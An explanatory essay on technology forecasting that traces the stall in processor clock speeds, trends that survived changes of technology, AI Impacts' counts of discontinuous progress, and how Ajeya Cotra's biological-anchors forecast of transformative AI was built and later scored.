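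Clock speed rose quickly in the 1990s. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young 2005), a lecture on Intel's chips, gives speeds of 100 MHz for 1991, 400 MHz for 1997, 2 GHz for 2001 and 3.8 GHz for 2005. Faster transistors account for only part of this increase. Engineers also shortened the clock cycle by dividing each instruction into more, shorter steps, a technique called pipelining. The Intel 80386 of 1985 had two pipeline stages, and the Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speed had risen only as fast as transistor speed, processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz.

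### The megahertz myth

A longer pipeline raises the clock speed by more than it raises performance. Processors predict which instructions will come next, and after a wrong prediction they discard the unfinished work in the pipeline, so they lose more work when the pipeline has more stages.

Before the Pentium 4 went on sale, Tom's Hardware's *Intel Roadmap News 10/2000* (2000) predicted that it would be slower than the Pentium III at the same clock speed. But it would start at 1.4 GHz, 40% above the fastest Pentium III. If it did, for example, 20% less work per cycle, it would be only 12% faster overall.

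Intel's competitors had a commercial reason to explain that clock speed alone didn't determine performance. In July 2001 Apple gave a presentation on what it called the "megahertz myth", in which an 867 MHz Macintosh beat a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 at image editing. Apple had chosen the tests, so the size of the win proves little, but its point was correct. That October AMD began naming its processors by a performance rating instead of their clock speed. Its Athlon XP 1800+ ran at 1.53 GHz, and buyers understood "1800+" to mean that it kept up with a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4.

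Intel's managers knew clock speed was an incomplete measure. When Intel demonstrated a 3.5 GHz prototype in 2001, its executive vice president Paul Otellini said raw speed was important but not enough, according to CIOL's *Intel displays 3.5 GHz Pentium 4*. Intel switched to model numbers in 2004.

These warnings were about comparing different designs at one point in time, so someone could accept all of them and still expect clock speeds to keep rising.

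### Why smaller transistors could run faster

That expectation had a physical basis. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every part of a transistor and reduce its voltage in the same proportion. The power a chip uses for switching is

P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit has to move for each volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock speed, and α is the share of the circuit that switches in an average cycle.

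Suppose engineers make a new generation of transistors 0.7 times as long and wide as the last and lower the voltage by the same factor. Each transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7), and its capacitance falls to 0.7 times the old value. It also switches faster, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses half as much power, so the chip gets no hotter. Engineers call this *Dennard scaling*.

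Chipmakers did not follow these rules closely. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) reports that in each generation voltage had historically fallen to 0.85 times its old value, instead of 0.7, while clock speed had doubled. The table applies the power formula to that record and to two cases in which voltage stops falling. In every row, the transistors shrink to 0.7 times their old length and width, and α stays the same.

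| One generation of shrinking | Voltage | Clock speed | Power per transistor | Power per unit of area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennard's rules | 0.7× | 1.4× | 0.5× | 1× |
| Historical practice | 0.85× | 2× | 1× | 2.1× |
| Voltage fixed, clock rises | 1× | 1.4× | 1× | 2× |
| Voltage fixed, clock fixed | 1× | 1× | 0.7× | 1.4× |

If voltage stays fixed and the clock keeps rising, the power used by a chip of the same size goes from 100 watts to 400 watts in two generations. Even if the clock stops rising, heat per unit of area rises by 40% a generation unless designers leave more of the chip idle.

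Danowitz and colleagues found that from the 80386 to the Pentium 4, transistor dimensions shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold. The formula implies that power per unit of area should have risen 200-fold. It rose only about 32-fold because designers found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Those savings had stopped growing by about 2012.

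Voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, to keep it fast. Leakage rises roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt the threshold drops. Danowitz and colleagues put leakage at about 30% of switching power in a well-designed chip, so a 100-watt chip would use about 77 watts for switching and lose 23 to leakage. Lowering its supply voltage from 1.2 to 1.1 volts and its threshold by the same amount would save about 12 watts of switching power but add nearly 190 watts of leakage.

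### Forecasts of 10 and 15 gigahertz

In its public forecasts, Intel assumed that engineers would find a way around this. AnandTech's title *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* sums up the company's plans as of 2000. In 2002, shortly before Intel launched a 3 GHz Pentium 4, its chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, said in Tokyo that desktop chips would reach 15 GHz and hold one billion transistors by 2010. IT World Canada, which reported the speech, added that Intel thought the Pentium 4 design could reach about 10 GHz.

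Gelsinger's forecast that clock speed would rise from 3 to 15 GHz in eight years required growth of 22% a year, less than the roughly 35% a year of the previous decade. Like the 1949 forecast of a 1.5-ton computer, it was a cautious extrapolation. He was right about the transistors, since Intel's six-core desktop chip of 2010 had about 1.17 billion. But that chip ran at 3.3 GHz, so his clock speed forecast was 4.5 times the actual figure.

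The chip industry also made joint forecasts in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The 2001 edition drew on 839 experts and covered the next 15 years. The table gives the clock speeds in five editions, in GHz. The 1999 figures come from Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) and the 2001 figures from Allan and colleagues. The rest come from the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) and *Executive Summary* (2005 and 2007).

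| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | Intel's fastest desktop chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | – | – | – | 2.0 |
| 2005 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4.7 | under 4 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 5.9 | under 4 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 9.2 | about 4 |

A few IBM server and mainframe chips ran faster than Intel's, at up to 5.2 GHz in 2010, but nothing on sale came near 15 GHz.

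The 1999 edition, the oldest, was the most accurate for 2005. Clock speed had grown fivefold between 1997 and 2001, and the 2001 and 2003 editions projected much faster growth than the 1999 edition had, just before clock speed stopped rising. The 2005 edition repeated the 2003 clock figures to the megahertz for every year both editions covered, and extended them to 73 GHz in 2020. It listed 5.2 GHz for 2005, when Intel's fastest chip ran at 3.8 GHz.

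ITRS corrected this in 2007. It still expected transistors to become about 17% faster each year, but it cut its forecast for annual growth in clock speed to 8% so that a chip would stay within about 200 watts. The forecast date for reaching around 15 GHz moved from 2010 to beyond 2022. The 2011 edition lowered the growth rate again, to about 4%, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online comment on the roadmaps.

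These tables can be read as both targets and forecasts. Allan and colleagues describe the roadmap as a challenge that sets out what the industry must develop to keep up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A target can be useful even if nobody meets it. But the same article also calls the roadmap the industry's "best current estimate" of its research needs, and anyone planning software or computer purchases around the tables would have used them as forecasts.

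A careful reader could also have found a conflict in the tables. For 2010, the 2001 edition listed 0.6 volts and 11.5 GHz. The 2003 edition raised the voltage to 1.0 and the clock to 15.1 GHz but kept the power limit at 218 watts. With the 2003 edition's voltage, clock speed and number of transistors, the power formula gives roughly 1,100 watts for a 2010 chip, assuming that capacitance shrinks with transistor size. To reach the forecast clock speed within the power limit, designers would therefore have had to cut the share of the chip that switches in each cycle by about a factor of five.

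The experts knew in general terms that power was a problem. Allan and colleagues warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed their power limits more than 25-fold by 2016, and discussed chips with several processors as one response. Gelsinger had written about "fundamental power limitations" in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), a year before he forecast 15 GHz. The industry misjudged how soon the limit would take effect and whether clever design could delay it.

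### Tejas and the turn to several cores

Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* that Intel cancelled its fastest planned chips in May 2004. These were Tejas, the next Pentium 4, which was due in 2005, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. Intel moved engineers to chips with two *cores*, which are complete processors that share one piece of silicon, and brought those chips forward by 12 to 18 months.

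Accounts differ on why Intel cancelled Tejas. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to the chips' power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency chips with Intel's newest manufacturing process. An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering problems had nothing to do with it and that dual-core chips made more business sense. The same article mentions reports that Tejas used even more power than Prescott. The technical and business reasons are compatible, since a chip that runs too hot is also a poor product.

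Two slower cores make sense because of the V² in the power formula. Suppose a designer lowers a core's clock speed by 20% and this allows a 20% lower voltage. The core's switching power falls to 0.8³, or about half, of its original value. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times as much work, if the work can be divided between them.

Adding transistors to a single core had also become inefficient. After adjusting for better manufacturing, Danowitz and colleagues found that a processor's performance grew with roughly the 0.37 power of its transistor count. Doubling the transistors in one core therefore made it about 29% faster. Using the extra transistors for a second core could double the output.

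Kunle Olukotun and colleagues had already made the case in 1996 for putting several processors on a single chip, according to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*. But while clock speeds were rising quickly, software companies had little reason to rewrite their programs for several cores, because the next processor would run existing programs faster anyway.

### What kept improving

Transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds levelled off. In the 25 years after the 80386 processor, the area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000, and the number of transistors on a chip rose 16,000-fold, partly because chips became larger.

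Individual cores also kept improving, though more slowly than before. Danowitz and colleagues found that each new design between 2005 and 2011 raised single-core performance, even after they accounted for clock speed and the size of the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Designers had returned to shorter pipelines that did more work in each cycle.

The benchmark behind that finding somewhat overstates the improvement in hardware, because its scores also rise when compilers, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, get better. Scores on Libquantum, one of the several test programs in the benchmark, rose 18-fold on the same chip design because better compilers reorganised the program's main loop. Some of the "single-core" scores may also have benefited from compilers that divided the work among several cores.

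### Which programs gained

Extra cores help only with the part of a program that can be divided. If a share p of the running time can be split evenly among n cores, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

This is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. The undivided part soon takes up most of the running time, as the table shows.

| Share that can be divided | 4 cores | 16 cores | 1,000 cores |
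| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6× | 1.9× | 2.0× |
| 90% | 3.1× | 6.4× | 9.9× |
| 99% | 3.9× | 13.9× | 91× |
| 99.9% | 4.0× | 15.8× | 500× |

Programs in which each step needs the result of the one before gained the least from additional cores. Examples include much ordinary office software and simulations that run through many short time steps in order. Before about 2005, such programs became faster with every new processor, without changes to their code. Afterwards, their speed depended on single cores, which improved more slowly.

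Neural network computation is highly parallel because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produces a million results, and a computer can calculate each one without waiting for the others. Graphics processors suit this work because their designers had already traded high clock speeds for many simple cores, in order to calculate many points of an image at once.

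Two Nvidia products show that chips kept getting faster mainly by adding cores. The GTX 580 of 2010, which researchers used to train the image-recognition network AlexNet, had 512 cores running at about 1.5 GHz and could do about 1.6 trillion operations a second. The H100 of 2022 has 16,896 cores at about 2 GHz and can do about 67 trillion of the same kind. That is a 42-fold increase, or about 37% a year, with a factor of 33 from more cores and only 1.3 from faster clocks. The H100 also uses nearly three times as much power and costs far more, so the gain per watt or per dollar is smaller. But operations per second per chip grew faster over those twelve years than clock speed had between 1991 and 2005.

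Some of the work in a neural network is serial. A language model generates each token after the previous one, so a single long answer takes time no matter how many chips are available. Developers can keep the chips busy by serving many users at once, which increases total output but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

When clock speed stopped rising, progress therefore slowed a lot for some programs and hardly at all for others. To predict the effect on a particular use, a forecaster in 2005 needed to know how much of the work could run in parallel, which a chart of clock speeds could not show.

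## Which measures survived a change of technology, and how often do trends jump?

Clock speed stalled in the mid-2000s, but the price of a calculation kept falling, as it had through several earlier changes of technology. A few other measures have similar records. These records are the best evidence that a forecaster can extend a trend without knowing which technology will sustain it.

### Three curves that outlasted their technologies

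The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 computing devices from seven technologies: hand calculation, mechanical calculators, electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. He gave hand calculation a speed of 1, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds or multiplying them in 80 seconds. By this measure, computing power rose about 2 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. The inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell 7.1 trillion-fold over the same period.

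The price fell by an average of 19% a year. Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates, where doubling every year counts as 69%, so a 19% fall means the price halved about every 3.6 years. The growth rates below are also logarithmic unless given as multiples.

No single test suits both a clerk with a pencil and a modern PC, so Nordhaus joined several into one index. He used addition speed for the oldest devices, formulas combining speed and memory for mid-century computers, and suites of test programs for recent ones. Errors could have built up at each join, so a colleague checked the index by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the index, which is very close for a comparison across 150 years.

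Nordhaus also recorded cycles per second, a component measure. The table gives figures for the median device in each period, and the last column divides computing power by cycles per second.

| Period | Computing power (by hand = 1) | Cycles per second | Power per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 0.75 | 24 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 25,000 | 0.07 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 180,000 | 0.7 |
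| 1960s | 2.9 million | 1 million | 2.9 |
| 1970s | 75 million | 5.6 million | 13 |
| 1980s | 150 million | 8 million | 19 |
| 1990s | 40 billion | 182 million | 220 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 1.8 billion | 470 |

Computing power rises in every row, but computing power per cycle first falls about 350-fold and then rises about 7,000-fold. Early electronic machines ran through cycles very quickly but needed many for each calculation (ENIAC took 20 for one addition). Across the computers of the 1940s, cycle speed rose 33,000-fold while computing power grew 94-fold. After that, cycle speed understated progress. A chart of tube counts would have ended with the transistor.

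Nordhaus's data end at about the time clock speed stopped rising. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed.

In the 1990s Nordhaus had done similar work on lighting. He burned 20 pounds of wood, then lit a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, and measured the light of each with a light meter, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists his efficiency results: about 0.1 lumens per watt for a spermaceti candle, 2.6 for the electric bulb of 1883, 14 for a filament bulb of 1990, and 68 for a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992. From the candles of 1800 to the fluorescent lamp, efficiency rose about 680-fold, or 3.4% a year. Each kind of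 light source improved over time, but Our World in Data's *Light at Night* shows that in Britain switching from one to the next brought larger gains.

Whether the price of light rose or fell depends on the measure. Nordhaus calculated that the prices of the things people bought to make light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017). Over the same period, the price of one lumen of light for one hour (a lumen-hour) fell more than a hundredfold.

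Particle accelerators, which smash particles together so that physicists can study what comes out, provide the third curve. In 1954, M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron, observed that new machines raised the energy record tenfold every six years, according to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*. *Big and Small* (2010) puts the rise at 10 billion-fold in the 60 years from 1930, which is the same rate, about 47% a year.

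Livingston's curve continued through one change of technology only because physicists converted its unit. Early accelerators fired a beam at a fixed target. Colliders, which began running in the 1960s, send two beams into each other head-on. Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020), in *Modern and Future Colliders*, give the energy available in each kind of collision, where E is the energy of a beam and m is the energy equivalent of the target particle's mass:

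fixed target: √(2 × E × m)

two equal beams: 2 × E

Setting the two equal shows that a collider with beams of energy E matches a fixed-target machine with a beam of 2E² / m, where m is about 0.94 GeV (billion electronvolts) for protons. The ISR, a proton collider that opened in 1971, had beams of 31 GeV, less than half the 76 GeV that a Soviet fixed-target machine had reached in 1967. By the formula, though, the ISR was equivalent to a fixed-target machine of about 2,100 GeV. The conversion is legitimate because the energy of the collision determines which particles can appear, so anyone who kept following the trend in beam energy alone would have been misled.

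### Envelope curves and functional performance

A single technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. In the 1960s, Robert Ayres proposed that forecasters could extend an *envelope curve* drawn along the tops of successive S-curves. This envelope can keep rising steadily even as each technology under it levels off.

Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling r times as high as the last one's and arrives T years later. The envelope then grows at

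ln r / T per year

If the ceiling rises 100-fold every 12 years, the envelope rises tenfold every six years, as Livingston's did. A forecaster who extends the envelope assumes that replacements will keep arriving at about the same intervals and with about the same gains, though the past curve doesn't guarantee either. But the forecaster doesn't have to name the next technology, which is often the hardest part to predict.

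*From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?* (Panofsky, 1983) shows how hard it is to predict which technology will prevail. Near the end of the Second World War, the physicist Luis Alvarez argued that a cyclotron's cost rises with the cube of its energy, while a linear accelerator's cost rises only in proportion to its energy. Ten times the energy would cost 1,000 times as much in a cyclotron and ten times as much in a linear accelerator, so Alvarez predicted that all proton accelerators would eventually be linear. His comparison was right for the machines he considered, but his prediction failed because designers of circular machines invented ways to keep particles in step and in a narrow beam, which changed how their costs grew. The record energy across all types of accelerator stayed on its trend.

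Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee took a more systematic approach in 2006. They first listed the jobs that information technology does (storing, transporting and transforming information), then chose measures for each, such as megabits stored per dollar or calculations per second per dollar. They called these *functional performance metrics*. Each improved roughly exponentially over about a century, although the leading technology changed several times. Choosing the job before looking at the data makes it harder to pick a measure just because its trend looks smooth.

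### Surviving a substitution and still bending

A functional measure can survive every change of technology and still produce a very inaccurate forecast if new technologies change the growth rate, as they did in computing. Nordhaus found a break in the computing trend around 1944. Before then, computing improved by around 3% a year. From 1945 to 1980 the price of a calculation fell 37% a year, and after 1980 it fell 64% a year. A forecaster in 1945 who extended the 3% trend would have expected calculations to be about three times cheaper by 1980. At the rate Nordhaus measured, they became about 420,000 times cheaper.

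Growth in accelerator energy slowed instead. Panofsky warned in 1983 that the exponential growth might not last. New methods had repeatedly lowered the cost per unit of energy, but he knew of no technology likely to keep lowering it. He wrote that either a new technology would take over or the drive towards higher energies would have to end. His chart of electron–positron colliders extrapolated their trend to 2,600 GeV by 2000. The largest one, LEP, closed that year after reaching 209 GeV.

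Shiltsev and Zimmermann find that collision energy grew about tenfold a decade until the early 1990s. The Tevatron, which started in 1987, eventually collided particles at 1.96 TeV (trillion electronvolts), and the Large Hadron Collider, which started in 2009, has reached more than 13 TeV. Measured between those start dates, energy grew about 2.4-fold a decade. Even the most ambitious proposed proton colliders would not restore the old trend, according to *Hadron Colliders* (2026). No new technology has yet arrived to continue it, and each machine now takes decades and billions of dollars to build.

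### How AI Impacts counted jumps

Curves like these are famous because they lasted, so they provide little evidence of how often trends jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for trends that had jumped. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that researchers collected about ninety suggestions through online questions, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. They then looked for good data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

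They scored each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure grows by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new machine takes it to 800. Those 200 units would normally take 100 years, and five years passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend that grows g-fold a year, a new record k times the old one, set t years later, scores

ln k / ln g − t years

The first term is the formula for how far a substitution can shift a forecast date. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if, judging by eye, they thought it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

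*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress. Ten events caused the 14 jumps that were both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes each event, and the table adds whether one technology replaced another.

| Event | Measure that jumped | Size in years | Substitution? |
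| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | No |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable for ship |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | No |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Cable for ship |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | No |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aeroplane for ship |
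| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | No |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 | Fission for chemical explosive |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 | Rocket for aeroplane |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | Arguably, ceramic for metal |

Five of the ten were clear substitutions, and the superconductor is a sixth if a new class of material counts. The others were mostly much larger versions of existing things.

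In at least two cases the new technology had been improving gradually, but the measure did not yet include it. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships. Missiles followed the same pattern, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. A forecaster who had plotted rockets separately could have predicted that jump.

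Most changes of technology in the study caused no jump. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in accelerator energy, or in a measure of telecommunications that combines capacity with distance and covers 1840 to 2015. Horsepower became a poor way to rate engines when jets replaced propellers, but the only jump of that size in the airspeed record came in 1956, when jets were already well established.

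### The base rate

Large, robust jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, so a trend has about a 2% chance of such a jump during a twenty-year forecast. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as loose upper bounds because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. But some of the trends span thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the average may understate the modern rate.

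In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each and judged that 12 had shown a big discontinuity. He assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves four in 50, and he rounds that to about 10%. The one-third is a guess with a little support. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies he thought had probably jumped by a lot, and found large, robust jumps in three. Wikipedia's editors also favour important technologies, so the list isn't a random sample.

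Neither figure is the chance that a component measure will fail. In Nordhaus's data, relays, tubes, transistors and microprocessors all arrived between 1939 and 1971, so computing's main component changed three times in 32 years, or about once every eleven years. Such changes are much more common than hundred-year jumps in the job done.

Scoring jumps in years also makes fast-growing measures look smooth. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful per kilogram as the best of them. Those rounded figures give a score of about 5,600 years, while AI Impacts' more detailed estimate is 7,000. The same 2,250-fold improvement in the price of computing after 1980 would have scored 12 years. In a measure that grows fivefold a year, as AI training compute does, it would score less than five years, too few to be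 counted. A "large" jump in that measure would have to be a factor of about 10⁷⁰. The low base rate is therefore no evidence that a new technology couldn't cut the compute an AI needs by a factor of a thousand.

Changes in the growth rate may matter more to forecasters than single jumps. Grace counted relatively sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, rather than the old growth rate continuing from a higher level.

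### Hindsight and the disk drive

These results suggest measuring how well a technology does its job instead of measuring its parts. One objection is that people identify the right job only after the technology has changed. Nuclear weapons represent 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear progress per dollar. Someone could therefore choose kilograms to show a jump or dollars to show a smooth curve. One commenter on Sempere's post complained that anything can be made to look continuous with enough archives, variables and hindsight.

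AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the measures people care about most should improve more smoothly, because people search hard for improvements in them and usually find many small ones. The later data fit this. Grace separates features of products, such as the size of a ship, from the other measures in the study. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. But this only helps a forecaster who knows what people will care about.

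Clayton Christensen's history of disk drives in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) shows how the measure buyers care about can change. In 1981, minicomputer makers bought 8-inch drives that held 60 megabytes and cost about $3,000, or $50 a megabyte. The new 5.25-inch drives held 10 megabytes, cost about $2,000, or $200 a megabyte, and took about five times as long to find data, so they were worse on every measure the minicomputer makers used. But they took up about a quarter of the space and weighed 6 pounds instead of 21, and desktop computer makers wanted a small, light drive with a low total price. Cost per megabyte is a functional measure, but it gave forecasters no sign that the small drives would win.

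The small drives then improved until they held enough for minicomputers too. Christensen argues that once a product offers more of one quality than buyers can use, they start choosing by another, such as size, reliability or convenience. The pattern repeated with 3.5-inch drives, which suited portable computers.

Disk drives are a weaker counterexample for forecasts of capability than for forecasts of sales. The price of a megabyte kept falling through every change of drive size, so a forecaster could have used it to predict when a given amount of storage would become affordable, but not which drive people would buy.

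Curves that continued after they were published are also evidence against the hindsight objection. Livingston described his in 1954, and it held for nearly forty years. Coyle and Hampton found that computing costs kept falling after Nordhaus's last data point, on kinds of chip that barely feature in his data. But the clock speed forecasts in the chip industry's published roadmaps, prepared by hundreds of experts, failed within a few years. Livingston's curve lasted longer partly because physicists replaced beam energy with a better measure when colliders arrived.

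## How do compute-anchored forecasts produce dates, and how have they scored?

In 2020, AI forecasters had no measure like the lumen-hour or the price of a calculation. ECI and the time horizon did not exist yet, and each benchmark covered a narrow skill for a few years at most. The most influential forecast of that period therefore relied on an input, training compute.

Ajeya Cotra's employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked instead in what year a developer could afford enough compute to train a *transformative* model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

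### Six guesses at the compute required

Nobody knew how much compute such a model would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated in several ways how much compute it had taken to "train" one. The medians and weights below come from a summary by Epoch AI. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

| Anchor | What the model needs | Median FLOP | Weight |
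| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing power, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
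| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

Even the simplest anchor, the lifetime anchor, involves a large judgement. Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP over the first 32 years of life (about a billion seconds). Her median for the anchor is 10,000 times higher, because human-built devices usually do worse than natural ones and because a much lower figure would have implied that AI systems already trained by 2020 were close to transformative.

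The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight and share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. N is the number of stretches of data of this length that training requires. It grows with the number of parameters in the network (its adjustable values), at a rate Cotra took from theory and experiments on existing networks.

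She set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's figure, to allow for 2020 designs being less refined than the brain. A network with the usual ratio of computation to parameters would then have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If H is 30 seconds, the short-horizon median of 10³² FLOP implies an N of about 3 × 10¹⁴, or roughly one stretch of data per parameter.

H was her largest source of uncertainty. A model that handles customer service calls might learn from feedback within minutes or less, because most replies depend only on what the caller has just said. But natural selection may have shaped some human abilities, and its feedback takes a generation. H concerns feedback during training, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes how long people need for the tasks that a finished AI can do. A model could in principle learn to do long tasks from short stretches of feedback.

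### From FLOP to a year

Cotra turned a compute requirement into a date by projecting three trends from 2025. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion and double every two years. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

Each trend had a limit. Spending could not exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and the price of compute would level off after falling a millionfold. Better algorithms could reduce the compute requirement from its 2020 level by at most 100-fold for the short-horizon anchor, 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

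The medium-horizon anchor shows how the division works. In a 2022 update, Cotra estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷. The anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 5 × 10³³ after five years of algorithmic progress. That is about 1.4 million times what $1 billion would buy, a gap of 20.4 doublings. Higher spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, cheaper compute 0.4 and better algorithms 0.5, for a total of 1.4. Dividing 20.4 by 1.4 gives 14.6 years, or late 2039, when the training run would cost about $157 billion.

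Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements and got a probability of about 8% that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, and she rounded her median to 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms would increase the capability gained from each FLOP every year, at a constant rate and up to a ceiling. Faster improvement would therefore make the forecast wrong. She also held constant the tenfold allowance between brains and models, the ratio of computation to parameters, and the way data needs grow with model size, all of which she based on the networks of 2020. Cotra also discussed sudden breakthroughs, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new kind of AI would make the calculation irrelevant.

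### Threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold

Scott Alexander scored the report in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used a report card that John Crox had published the year before on a later model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because training compute rose 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. (The two 3.6s are different quantities, and one is the expected total while the other is the measured growth in hardware use alone.)

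The forecasts of spending and of FLOP per dollar were fairly close, but they left out the growing length of training runs, which also adds compute. They also underestimated algorithmic improvement, putting it at about 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%.

A model near the medium-horizon anchor needs about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. The table gives the time needed to get there at different growth rates. To separate the two errors, we assume that the expected 3.6-fold growth was the product of 1.3-fold growth from algorithms and about 2.8-fold growth from training compute.

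| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's trends after 2025, medium horizon | 2.6× | 28.5 |
| Expected growth, by Alexander's account | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Only training compute corrected | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 |
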